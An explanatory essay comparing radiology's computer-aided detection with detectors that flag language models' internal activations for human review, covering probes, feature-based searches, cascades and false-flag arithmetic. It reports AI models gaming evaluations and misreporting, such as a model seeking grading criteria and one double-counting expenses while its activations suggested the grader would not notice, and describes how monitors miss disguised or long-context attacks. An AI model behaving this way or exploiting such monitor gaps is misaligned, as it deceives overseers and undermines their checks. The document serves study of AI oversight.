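# What Radiology's Experience with Computer-Aided Detection Predicts for Machine-Flagged Model Internals

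## What are computer-aided detection and machine-flagged internals?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on a medical image for a human reader to judge. Radiologists in the United States have used it since 1998 on mammograms, the X-ray images that can reveal breast cancer, and for most of that time researchers have measured how the marks affect the radiologists. AI companies have recently begun to do something similar by running detectors over their language models' internals, the numbers a model computes while it works, and passing high-scoring cases to a person. Researchers have studied these reviewers far less closely than they have studied radiologists.

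A radiologist at a screening clinic checks a routine mammogram, two X-rays of each breast, and finds nothing that worries her. She then switches on the software, which puts small symbols over some white specks in the left breast and a denser patch in the right. She looks at both again. The specks are probably harmless calcium, and the patch is probably ordinary tissue overlapping in the image. She has to decide whether she is sure enough to send the woman home.

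A reviewer at an AI company instead examines a transcript, the written record of what a model read, reasoned, did and answered. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one flagged transcript in the technical report that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. During training, the model searched a computer's files for anything about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A detector flagged the transcript because an internal signal labelled "strategic manipulation" was high during the search. The reviewer sees a few ordinary file-search commands with an alarming label beside them, and has to work out whether the model was looking for a way to cheat or getting to know an unfamiliar machine.

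### Looking for something rare

Breast screening examines women who have no symptoms, so nearly all of them are healthy. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reported that screening found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women screened. Each round finds fewer cancers per 1,000 women in the United States, where women usually return sooner than the three years standard in England. Lee, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, followed up 458,175 American examinations made with tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that builds a layered picture of the breast. This section uses their counts to define most of its terms. "Recalled" means the clinic called the woman back for further tests.

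| | Cancer diagnosed within a year | No cancer diagnosed within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 2,638 | 35,565 | 38,203 |
| Not recalled | 380 | 419,592 | 419,972 |
| Total | 3,018 | 455,157 | 458,175 |

Prevalence is the share of examined cases that have the problem, here 3,018 of 458,175, or between six and seven per thousand. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the reader catches, here 2,638 of 3,018, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the reader correctly passes, here 419,592 of 455,157, or 92.2%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, here 2,638 cancers among 38,203 recalls, or 6.9%.

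These radiologists were right about more than nine in ten healthy women, but they still recalled about thirteen healthy women for every one with cancer, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. If the disease were ten times rarer and the radiologists were just as accurate, fewer than one in a hundred recalled women would have cancer.

A recall is only a request for further imaging. After that imaging, the radiologists in the same data recommended a biopsy, which means removing a small tissue sample for testing, in 7,546 cases. Doctors performed 6,490 of these biopsies and found cancer in 2,303, a little over a third.

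The 380 cancers in the "not recalled" row are harder to interpret, because readers' mistakes explain only some interval cancers. An interval cancer is one found between two screening rounds, after a screen that did not catch it. *Breast screening information for women diagnosed with breast cancer between screening appointments*, a British government leaflet, puts the rate at about 3 for every 1,000 women with a normal result over the three years to their next appointment. Most of these cancers grew after the screen. Some were present but did not show on the X-ray, and in a small number the people checking the images may have missed something visible.

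Many European programmes guard against those mistakes with double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports results for 22,673 mammograms read this way. At least one reader noticed an abnormality in 6.3% of them, which sent the case to a consensus conference, and the conference recalled 3.1% of the women. Screening found 115 cancers, and another 15 surfaced within a year. The conference had discussed six of those 15, and the clinic had recalled five of the women for more tests. Noticing a suspicious place and judging it correctly are separate steps, and a second reader, human or machine, helps most directly with noticing.

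### The software and the rules for using it

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was meant to be a cheaper second reader. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system for mammography, the ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes a device that draws the radiologist's attention to regions of the image after the initial reading, to reduce "observational oversights". The FDA used almost the same words when it approved a competitor, MammoReader, in January 2002.

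*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes standard practice, in which the radiologist views the mammogram without CAD, then switches on the marks, re-examines the image and only then reaches a conclusion. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that because CAD does not mark everything suspicious, radiologists must not drop a finding of their own just because it has no mark. Under these two rules, CAD can add to a radiologist's findings but not remove any. In principle, a radiologist who follows both rules and reads as carefully as before will therefore catch at least as many cancers with CAD as without it, with some extra recalls. If a study finds that readers miss more cancers with CAD, that is evidence that they were not using it as intended, or that they looked less carefully the first time because they knew they would look again.

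Use of CAD spread quickly once Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for it in 2002. Radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 they used it on 74% of those for Medicare patients, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). The same paper found that CAD did not improve accuracy in ordinary practice.

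"Older CAD" here means the systems before deep learning. *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* calls them rule-based, while *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* counts them as an application of machine learning. Both descriptions are partly right, because engineers decided which properties of a speck or a mass the program should measure, and a trained classifier often weighed those measurements. A deep-learning system learns what to measure from large collections of past mammograms with known outcomes.

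The newer products also change how radiologists carry out the reading. According to FDA documents catalogued by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy, the makers of the deep-learning system MammoScreen intend it for use during the reading. It assigns a level of suspicion to each finding, each breast and the whole mammogram, and a later version can also consider the woman's earlier mammograms. Other new systems recommend recall or no recall without marking the image, according to Patterson and Kunar. When an aid is on from the start, the radiologist never takes an unaided first look, so evidence about older CAD does not automatically apply to newer products, even within radiology.

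### Signals inside a language model

A large language model reads text in small pieces, which are words or parts of words. For each piece, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer before it produces the next piece of its answer. Patterns across these activations track what the text is about and, to some extent, what the model is doing with it, although nobody designed them for people to read.

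Part of the calculation is a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determine how strongly each earlier piece of text feeds into the current step. A reviewer can view these weights as highlighting over the transcript. The highlighting shows which passages the model drew on, but not what it computed from them.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, researchers collect examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, record the activations in each, and fit the classifier to tell them apart. The probe then scores each new stretch of text, and someone must choose the score at which a transcript goes to a human. Even a probe that ranks cases well can miss most of the bad ones if that threshold is set to allow few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception in AI agents (models that use tools to carry out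 tasks), tried a probe for falsification by replaying the agents' transcripts through a second model and reading that model's activations. The probe scored 0.979 on a common summary measure of how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral steps, it caught 56.8% of the falsified runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9%.

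A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without needing a collection of lies to start from, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features, and many of them tend to respond to one recognisable concept each. People infer the concept from the texts that activate the feature most strongly. "Strategic manipulation" in the Claude transcript was one such feature, and its name is an interpretation. The feature may also respond when the model is only reading about manipulation or writing a story with a manipulative character. Anthropic tries to filter out these cases before anyone reviews the rest.

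Flagging a model's internals is attractive because the model may not write down what gives it away. *Telling FIBS*, a 2026 paper on probes for sabotage and deception, reports that its probes worked without access to the model's written reasoning and performed nearly as well as the best text-reading monitors at a fraction of the cost. The paper recommends probes for any deployment of a potentially risky model, but concedes that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. If developers take that advice and don't leave all the flags for other models to judge, many people will end up judging them.

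### Two ways to trust a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. It produces two errors, which psychologists call commission and omission.

An error of commission is acting on a wrong flag. The radiologist sees the software's mark on the overlapping tissue and recalls a woman she would otherwise have cleared. The reviewer writes up an innocent file search as attempted cheating. In the table above, this error moves healthy women from "not recalled" to "recalled", which lowers specificity.

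An error of omission is missing something the machine did not flag. A radiologist may pass over a small tumour in an unmarked part of the breast because she relies on the marks to show her where to look. Similarly, a reviewer may skim a transcript with a low score and miss the line where the model misreports its results. In mammography, these errors move women with cancer from "recalled" to "not recalled", which lowers sensitivity.

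Neither error can be identified from a single case. A radiologist who misses an unmarked tumour might have missed it anyway, so showing that CAD contributed requires knowing what she would have done without it. Reader studies test this by having several readers judge the same prepared set of cases with and without the aid. Summarising laboratory work of this sort, Patterson and Kunar report that correct prompts reduce misses, wrong prompts produce more false alarms, and readers miss more cancers when CAD fails to mark them than when they read unaided.

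The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries, treats automation bias as a current risk that persists with new AI tools. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so a measurement from one setting is a poor guide to another.

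### The accuracy of the detector and the accuracy of its user

A detector's accuracy on its own can differ widely from the accuracy of a person using it. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, radiologists read a test set of old screening mammograms, including some from women who later developed interval cancers. The software alone had a specificity of 17.9%, so it marked something on about four in five of the cancer-free cases. Radiologists recalled 16.9% of those cases when reading conventionally and 23.9% when using the software, so they dismissed most of its false marks. The software's specificity would not have been enough to predict either recall rate. Device makers also recognize this distinction. The MammoScreen entry at Innolitics lists tests of the software alone separately from a study in which 14 radiologists read 240 screening cases.

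Radiology researchers have spent decades measuring how people perform with a detector's help, in laboratories and in clinics. Research on model internals has mostly measured the detector itself. The two jobs are broadly similar. A reviewer reads a transcript as a radiologist reads a scan, and deciding to investigate further is like recalling a patient for more tests. Real misconduct is also presumably rare, as cancer is. Reviewers might therefore respond to flags as radiologists did, but no published experiment appears to have given human reviewers the same transcripts with and without flags from the model's internals. For now, any answer drawn from radiology is an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two jobs are.

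## How does a detector pick out suspicious internals, and what does a reviewer see?

The similarity between a reviewer's job and a radiologist's depends partly on which flags reach the reviewer. CAD showed its marks directly to the radiologist. AI companies' detectors for model internals mostly send their flags to other software, which may block an answer, send the case to a larger model for a second check, or dismiss the flag, and human reviewers see only what remains.

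### How a probe scores a transcript

The simplest detector is a linear probe. To build one for cyberattacks, a researcher trains it on requests for help with an attack and on ordinary programming questions, using the activations from one layer, often near the middle of the model. In that layer, each token, or piece of text, has a list of several thousand numbers, h. The probe has a list of weights of the same length, w, and one extra number, b. It multiplies each number in h by the matching weight, adds up the products and then adds b:

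score = w · h + b

Training adjusts w and b until the attacks score high and the harmless questions score low. Scoring a new token then takes very little computation, because the language model already produces h when it processes the token.

Here is a tiny example with invented numbers. Suppose that each token had only two activations instead of thousands, and that training had settled on w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A programmer asks the model to stop a program that has frozen:

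| Token | h | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 − 1.0 − 1 | −1.0 |
| kill | (2.5, 1.0) | 5.0 − 1.0 − 1 | 3.0 |
| this | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.0 − 1.5 − 1 | −1.5 |
| process | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.0 − 0.5 − 1 | 0.5 |

A flag applies to a whole transcript, so the probe has to pool these four scores into one. Their mean is 0.25 and their maximum is 3.0. If the researcher sets the threshold at 2, a probe that uses the mean passes this harmless request, but one that uses the maximum flags it because of the single word "kill".

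The mean looks better here, but it fails on long transcripts. Suppose a real attack takes up ten tokens that each score 3 in a 10,000-token transcript, and every other token scores −1. The mean is −0.996, compared with −1 without the attack, so no usable threshold could separate the two transcripts.

The maximum would catch that attack easily, but it has the opposite problem. Suppose that a harmless token scores above 2 by accident only once in 10,000 times. If p is that chance and n is the number of tokens, the chance of at least one accident in the transcript is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

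| Length of harmless transcript | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10% |
| 10,000 tokens | 63% |
| 100,000 tokens | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that each token's score is independent of its neighbours'. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the true increase is slower, but a probe still has more chances to be wrong on a longer transcript. Older CAD probably had a similar problem, because every mammogram contains many places a system could mark. One system marked something on about four in five cancer-free cases.

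Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both failures at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted to catch people using Gemini models for cyberattacks. Some of their test prompts contained entire codebases, often close to a million tokens, and in some of these they put a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or before the last block of code. They set every probe's threshold using short prompts, as one might choose a threshold of 2 for the four-token request above.

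| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Probe adding up the maxima of 20 separate scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe averaging over ten-token windows, then taking the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The window method in the fourth row avoids most of these problems, because one odd word can't easily raise the average of ten tokens and a short harmful passage no longer disappears among a million harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments, although it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as parts of a story, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

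Someone must also decide how to weigh false flags against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues weighted the rate of false flags on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare and a false flag interrupts a legitimate user. For harmless questions about cybersecurity, they gave false flags less weight than misses. A company whose flags went to a reviewer first might reasonably choose a different threshold for the same probe.

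### Detectors that read features or attention

A sparse autoencoder feature can also serve as a detector. Its strength at each token is a weighted sum of the activations, much like a probe's score, with negative results usually set to zero. The autoencoder learns these weights without the labelled examples used to train a probe.

This helps when researchers have few real examples of the misconduct they are looking for. But it also means they have to find a feature that matches their concept, and there may not be a good one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary probes partly for this reason, citing work in which sparse autoencoders did not transfer reliably to monitoring tasks.

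A feature gives the reviewer more to examine than a score alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview prints each example with a transcript excerpt on the left and a panel about the feature on the right. The panel shows the passages from other texts that activated the feature most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to produce next. A reviewer can use it to check whether a label such as "security bypass" fits the feature. Like a CAD mark, a feature shows where to look, but it also suggests what is wrong there, and the reviewer has to judge both.

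Researchers can also train a detector on the model's attention patterns. A language model computes many sets of attention weights. For each set, a program can calculate what share of the attention goes to the user's instructions and what share goes to other text, such as a web page the model has just opened. A classifier can then learn which combinations of shares tend to come before trouble, such as the model obeying a command hidden in the page.

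Despite its name, an "attention probe" reads activations, as a linear probe does. It also learns a second list of weights, which set how much each token counts when the probe pools the scores. McKenzie and colleagues displayed the tokens' scores and how much each token counted for two messages. In one about laundering money, the words "money" and "launder" had high scores and also counted heavily, so the probe classified the message as high-stakes. In the other, "jammer" had a high score, but "research" and "purposes" counted for more, and the probe did not flag the message. A display like this can show a reviewer that a flag rests on one or two words. The companies described below read activations where they look at internals.

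### How Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's training

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model to look for misconduct. It began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and "reward hacking" (getting a good score in a way that the task's designers did not intend). For each concept, an automated process built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find features that responded to the concept. The researchers also added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

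They periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. For each transcript, software recorded the highest value the features reached at any token and flagged the transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a separate collection of transcripts used to establish which values are normal.

This kind of threshold is relative to the calibration set. If new transcripts resemble that set, about one in a hundred will exceed the threshold for any given feature, whether or not the model has done anything wrong. Watching more features flags more transcripts. With 20 unrelated features, about 18% would be flagged at least once. Because the software takes the maximum, long transcripts will probably be over-represented among the flags unless the calibration set contains transcripts of similar length.

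Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline removed those in which the model had only been reading or writing fiction about the concept. The pipeline then filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed only the most concerning ones.

A radiologist would be in a similar position if a second program deleted most of the CAD marks before she saw the image. The filtering probably makes the reviewers' work far more productive, since the detector's most predictable mistakes never reach them. But if Claude puts a real case of manipulation in the same cluster as a batch of short stories, the case is removed along with the stories, and the reviewers never see it. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts each stage removed, so outsiders cannot tell how often this might happen.

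One of the surviving transcripts shows how much was left for people to decide. The model was asked to make code changes that included deleting files. Because of a bug in Anthropic's training set-up, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The workaround was a valid solution, even though the label suggests something serious.

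Anthropic was still concerned that rewarding the result might teach the model to ignore restrictions elsewhere, if it internally represented the missing tool as a restriction and getting round it as wrong. A reviewer who looked only at the files would probably have passed this transcript, and one who relied on the label might have reported the model for wrongdoing. A reviewer needed to know how the training task worked to reach the more useful finding, that the task itself was faulty.

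Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline revealed, but it never trained the model directly on the feature activations. Doing so could have taught the model to suppress the signal while continuing the behaviour.

### Flags that go to another model

In other systems, the flag has an immediate effect, and there may be no reviewer. McKenzie and colleagues designed their probes to work with a second detector that uses more compute. The probes detect high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations in which the model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. A flag marks a conversation that deserves more careful monitoring and doesn't imply that anyone has done anything wrong.

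They trained the probes on the activations of the open model Llama-3.3-70B as it processed conversations generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They then tested the probes on six other collections of text, most of it written by people. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC, the measure on which the falsification probe scored 0.979, is here the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Medium-sized language models given the text did about as well but used roughly a million times as much computation.

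The probes did less well under a strict limit on false flags. When 1% of low-stakes conversations were wrongly flagged, the best probe caught about 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best text-reading model caught about 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the text-reading models could work alone where false flags directly affect users. They were more optimistic about using probes as a first filter, where a false flag only adds some computation.

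Real traffic would probably be harder than these tests. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's particular standard for what counts as high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found that people mostly agreed with them, but they had also removed the ambiguous conversations, which a working monitor can't do. When they tried to fool the probe, they found some simple mistakes. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". It could also miss requests that used ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering".

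In the combined system, or cascade, the probe scores every conversation and sends a chosen share to a language model, picking those with scores closest to the middle of the range, where the probe is least certain. The system then averages the probe's score with the language model's. The cascade did better than the probe or the language model alone, except when it used the largest language model tested. Even then, it came close to that model's accuracy with much less computation.

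McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the savings could go toward a stronger second stage, possibly including human review. Whereas the people who read Anthropic's clusters get the cases that look worst, reviewers in a cascade built on uncertainty would get borderline cases, where the probe's score is inconclusive. The cascade would settle the most suspicious cases without them.

Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini applies two thresholds to the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. If the score falls between them, another Gemini model reads the prompt and decides. In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since drawn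 on these findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini. A flag can trigger a safeguard before the model answers, and the published design does not include human review of flags.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers as a new safeguard for Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. While the model is writing, a classifier monitors its activations for patterns that suggest it may be about to produce harmful content. When the classifier finds such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user and a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms that the content is harmful, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the text resumes, and the user may have noticed only a pause.

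OpenAI also scans all conversations in two stages. Fast classifiers, some of which read activations, pick out anything related to biological and chemical weapons or to cyberattacks. A model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner then classifies the response and determines whether to block it. On deliberately difficult test cases, the whole system caught 94.8% of the biological ones and 80.6% of the cyber ones.

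People come in much later, and they look at accounts. If an account's activity reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may send the account for a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", a manual one. Possible outcomes include extra monitoring, restricted access and a ban. By this point the original signal from the activations is one item in a longer record of the customer's behaviour, and the reviewer is judging whether the customer is dangerous rather than whether the model did something wrong.

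In September 2026, before the release of its Astra model, OpenAI announced a further monitor, separate from the activation classifiers. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the monitor checks the model's written reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stops suspicious activity. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the system may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. Elsewhere the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The person who judges a flag may therefore be a customer in the middle of a job, who has no training in reviewing flags and wants the job finished.

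### Descriptions in place of scores

The detectors described so far produce a number, sometimes with a label, but a natural language autoencoder produces sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single token, in a slot where a word would normally go, and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.

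Training minimizes the squared distance, ‖h − ĥ‖², between the original list of activations, h, and its reconstruction, ĥ. A description that leaves out something important makes h harder to rebuild, so the verbalizer gradually learns to include it. The usual measure of success is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains. Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 1; the finished systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

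This procedure doesn't directly reward a description for being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by training both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions in plain English. The descriptions still sometimes contain invented details, so the researchers read them for themes and trust a claim more when it recurs over several tokens.

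Written descriptions of activations appeal to reviewers because they are more direct than a score or a highlighted word. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

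To count how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to turn the sentences back into flags. They picked 50 tokens at random from each transcript's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activations at each one. A second model judged whether each description showed awareness of being tested. If any of the 50 did, they flagged the whole transcript. Two of the researchers checked the judging model on 186 descriptions and agreed with it 97% of the time.

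This "any of 50" rule is another form of taking the maximum, and it has the same weakness. If the judge wrongly accepted one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, the method would falsely mark about 5% of transcripts. In ordinary programming sessions, where the model was not being tested, the method marked 2 of 50 transcripts. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the descriptions had correctly identified the topic, but the model had no particular reason to think it was being tested.

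Sampling can also miss relevant passages. In the blackmail test, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method marked. The responses ran to several thousand tokens, and 50 tokens chosen at random often included none from the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare tests or conditions.

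By July 2026 Anthropic was using these descriptions in a different kind of search. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that monitors of the model's behaviour first flagged transcripts as concerning. An investigator built on Claude then read the descriptions of the activations in those transcripts, looking for descriptions that seemed to conflict with the model's stated reasoning or contained more than the model had expressed. Claude grouped the findings and summarised the recurring themes, and people reviewed the result.

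The Opus 5 search selected transcripts by the model's behaviour and used internals to help explain them, whereas in April internal signals had determined which transcripts were examined. Selecting by behaviour should reduce the number of transcripts that reach the investigator only because a feature responded to a story or a news article. But it would also miss any transcript in which the model behaved normally while its activations showed something worrying, and finding such cases is one of the main reasons for looking at internals.

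In one finding, Opus 5's task was to audit expenses. A single receipt broke several overlapping rules, and adding up the charges would count it twice. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions at the same tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and did not mention the overlap.

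A reviewer could confirm the double counting and the missing note from the transcript alone. The imagined grader and the suggestion that the model expected not to be caught appear only in the descriptions. The reviewer may also have first seen the case in Claude's summary of a theme, "task represented as a graded evaluation", which would already have given them an interpretation of it.

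## How many flags are false, and what do readers do with them?

The flag on the double-counted receipt was worth reading. The number of false flags for each useful one depends heavily on how rare the misconduct is. When misconduct is very rare, even an accurate detector can produce flags that are almost all false.

### The arithmetic of rare problems

Take N cases. Let p be the prevalence, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-flag rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags (one minus the specificity). The detector then flags psN real problems and (1 − p)fN harmless cases. Dividing the first number by the total of the two gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels out:

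PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In breast screening, p is roughly 5 in 1,000. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) gives realistic values of s and f for a later version of the ImageChecker. That version correctly marked 94% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (s) and marked at least one place on 64% of normal mammograms (f). Nobody knows p for serious misconduct by AI models, so the transcript columns below use an assumed rate of 10 bad transcripts in a million and an assumed detector that catches nine of those 10.

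| | Screening with older CAD | Transcripts, f = 1% | Transcripts, f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Real problems | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Real problems flagged | 4.7 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 637 | 10,000 | 100 |
| PPV | 0.7% | 0.09% | 8% |

A CAD mark therefore raised a woman's chance of having cancer only slightly, from 0.5% before the software ran to 0.7% once it had marked something. If the mark helped the radiologist, it did so by showing where to look.

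Catching 90% of bad transcripts at a 1% false-flag rate would be more than double what McKenzie and colleagues' best probe achieved. But a reviewer using this imaginary detector would still read about 1,100 flagged transcripts for each bad one. At ten minutes per transcript, reading all the flagged transcripts would take one person about a year, compared with 18 hours for the stricter detector.

Raising the sensitivity barely changes the PPV. If the stricter detector caught all ten bad transcripts, its PPV would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%. The false-flag rate matters far more. For half the flags to be real, f must be about as small as ps, which here is nine in a million.

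### How often older CAD marked healthy breasts

The 64% in the table is not unusually high. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, software from a different manufacturer marked 82% of the cancer-free women. It made 340 marks on 120 cases (2.8 per case), 132 for specks of calcium and 208 for denser patches.

Even with so many marks, the software missed most of the cancers that were hardest to see. It marked 10 of the 11 that an expert could clearly see when looking at the old film afresh, but only 5 of the 20 that had left faint signs.

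The share of flags that are correct is lower when counted by mark than by woman. Gilbert and colleagues ran the ImageChecker at settings that should give about 2.5 false marks per woman. In a thousand women, it would make about 2,500 false marks and only a handful of correct ones on the five cancers among them. A radiologist checking every mark would therefore be wrong to dismiss one only once in several hundred times.

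Deep learning has not eliminated the problem of false flags. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a comparison in which newer AI software produced significantly more false positives than radiologists did.

### Readers dismissed most marks, including correct ones

Radiologists rejected most of these marks, much as one would expect from the arithmetic. In one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes, they rejected 97.4%.

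Gilbert and colleagues studied the same behaviour in eight British film readers, who used CAD to re-read about 10,000 screening mammograms from 1996. The readers had practised for two months to learn to dismiss false marks, using sets of films in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%. To see how the readers treated the marks, the researchers compared 315 women who had cancer at the time or developed it later with a random sample of 861 women who did not.

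The readers passed 515 of the 555 normal cases with at least one mark, or 93%. They recalled the other 7%, compared with 2% of the normal cases without a mark. When the software had correctly marked a cancer, they recalled 97 of the 119 women and passed the other 22.

The size of the mark also went with the decision. The ImageChecker drew a larger symbol where its algorithm found stronger evidence of cancer, and readers recalled more of the women with large marks for a mass:

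| Women recalled, by largest mark for a mass | Small mark | Large mark |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cases | 14 of 275 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) |
| Correctly marked cancers | 17 of 24 (71%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |

For cancers that showed only as specks of calcium, the size of the mark made no significant difference. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that readers want such specks biopsied whatever the mark's size.

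Bigger symbols may persuade people, but the table doesn't prove it. The software draws bigger symbols on places that look more like cancer, and those places presumably look more like cancer to radiologists too. The study can't separate the two explanations because no group of readers saw the same places with the symbols shrunk.

The best-known figure on ignored marks looks much worse than 22 of 119. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) reports that eight radiologists ignored, on average, 71% of the correct CAD marks. They assessed 300 sets of mammograms without CAD and with it. Of these, 234 were normal, and in the other 66 a radiologist had missed a cancer in ordinary practice.

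The two studies almost certainly counted different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Nishikawa's radiologists found more than half of the cancers without help, so the 71% makes sense only as a share of the cancers that they missed on their own and the software marked. Gilbert and colleagues counted every correctly marked cancer, including the obvious ones.

Suppose the software correctly marks 100 cancers, and a radiologist has already found 80 of them. If she dismisses 14 of the other 20 marks, she has dismissed 14% of all the correct marks, but 70% of the marks on cancers she had missed. The 70% figure is the better guide to what CAD contributes, because a mark on a cancer she has already found changes nothing.

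Data from another group of CAD readers fit this explanation and suggest that readers are least convinced by the marks they most need. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* reported that the readers recalled 160 of 201 women with cancer and ignored correct marks in only 16 cases. Most of the ignored marks were on subtle cancers, where readers dismissed 12 of 31. They also dismissed four of seven marks on distorted tissue, which lacks the clear outline of a mass, but only six of 117 on masses.

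Radiologists therefore dismiss correct marks mainly because they look at the marked cancer and judge it harmless. *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, a Diagnostic Imaging report on an early presentation of Nishikawa's results, says that radiologists were twice as likely to reject a mark when the cancer was visible in both X-ray views but the software had marked it in only one. They may have taken the missing second mark as evidence against the first.

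Radiologists would also have learned from using the software to expect little from it. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, Nishikawa and colleagues estimated that a radiologist who recognises only a third of the correct marks might read several thousand screening mammograms before finding CAD useful. At two false marks per mammogram, she would dismiss many thousands of marks, almost always correctly, before one showed her a cancer she would have missed.

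### How dismissed marks can still raise recalls

Nishikawa's radiologists ignored most of the marks, but CAD still led them to recall 12.1% more women and find 9.9% more cancers. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD* gives the underlying figures from the earlier presentation, in which recalls of normal cases rose from 76 of 234 to 85 and sensitivity rose from 58% to 64%.

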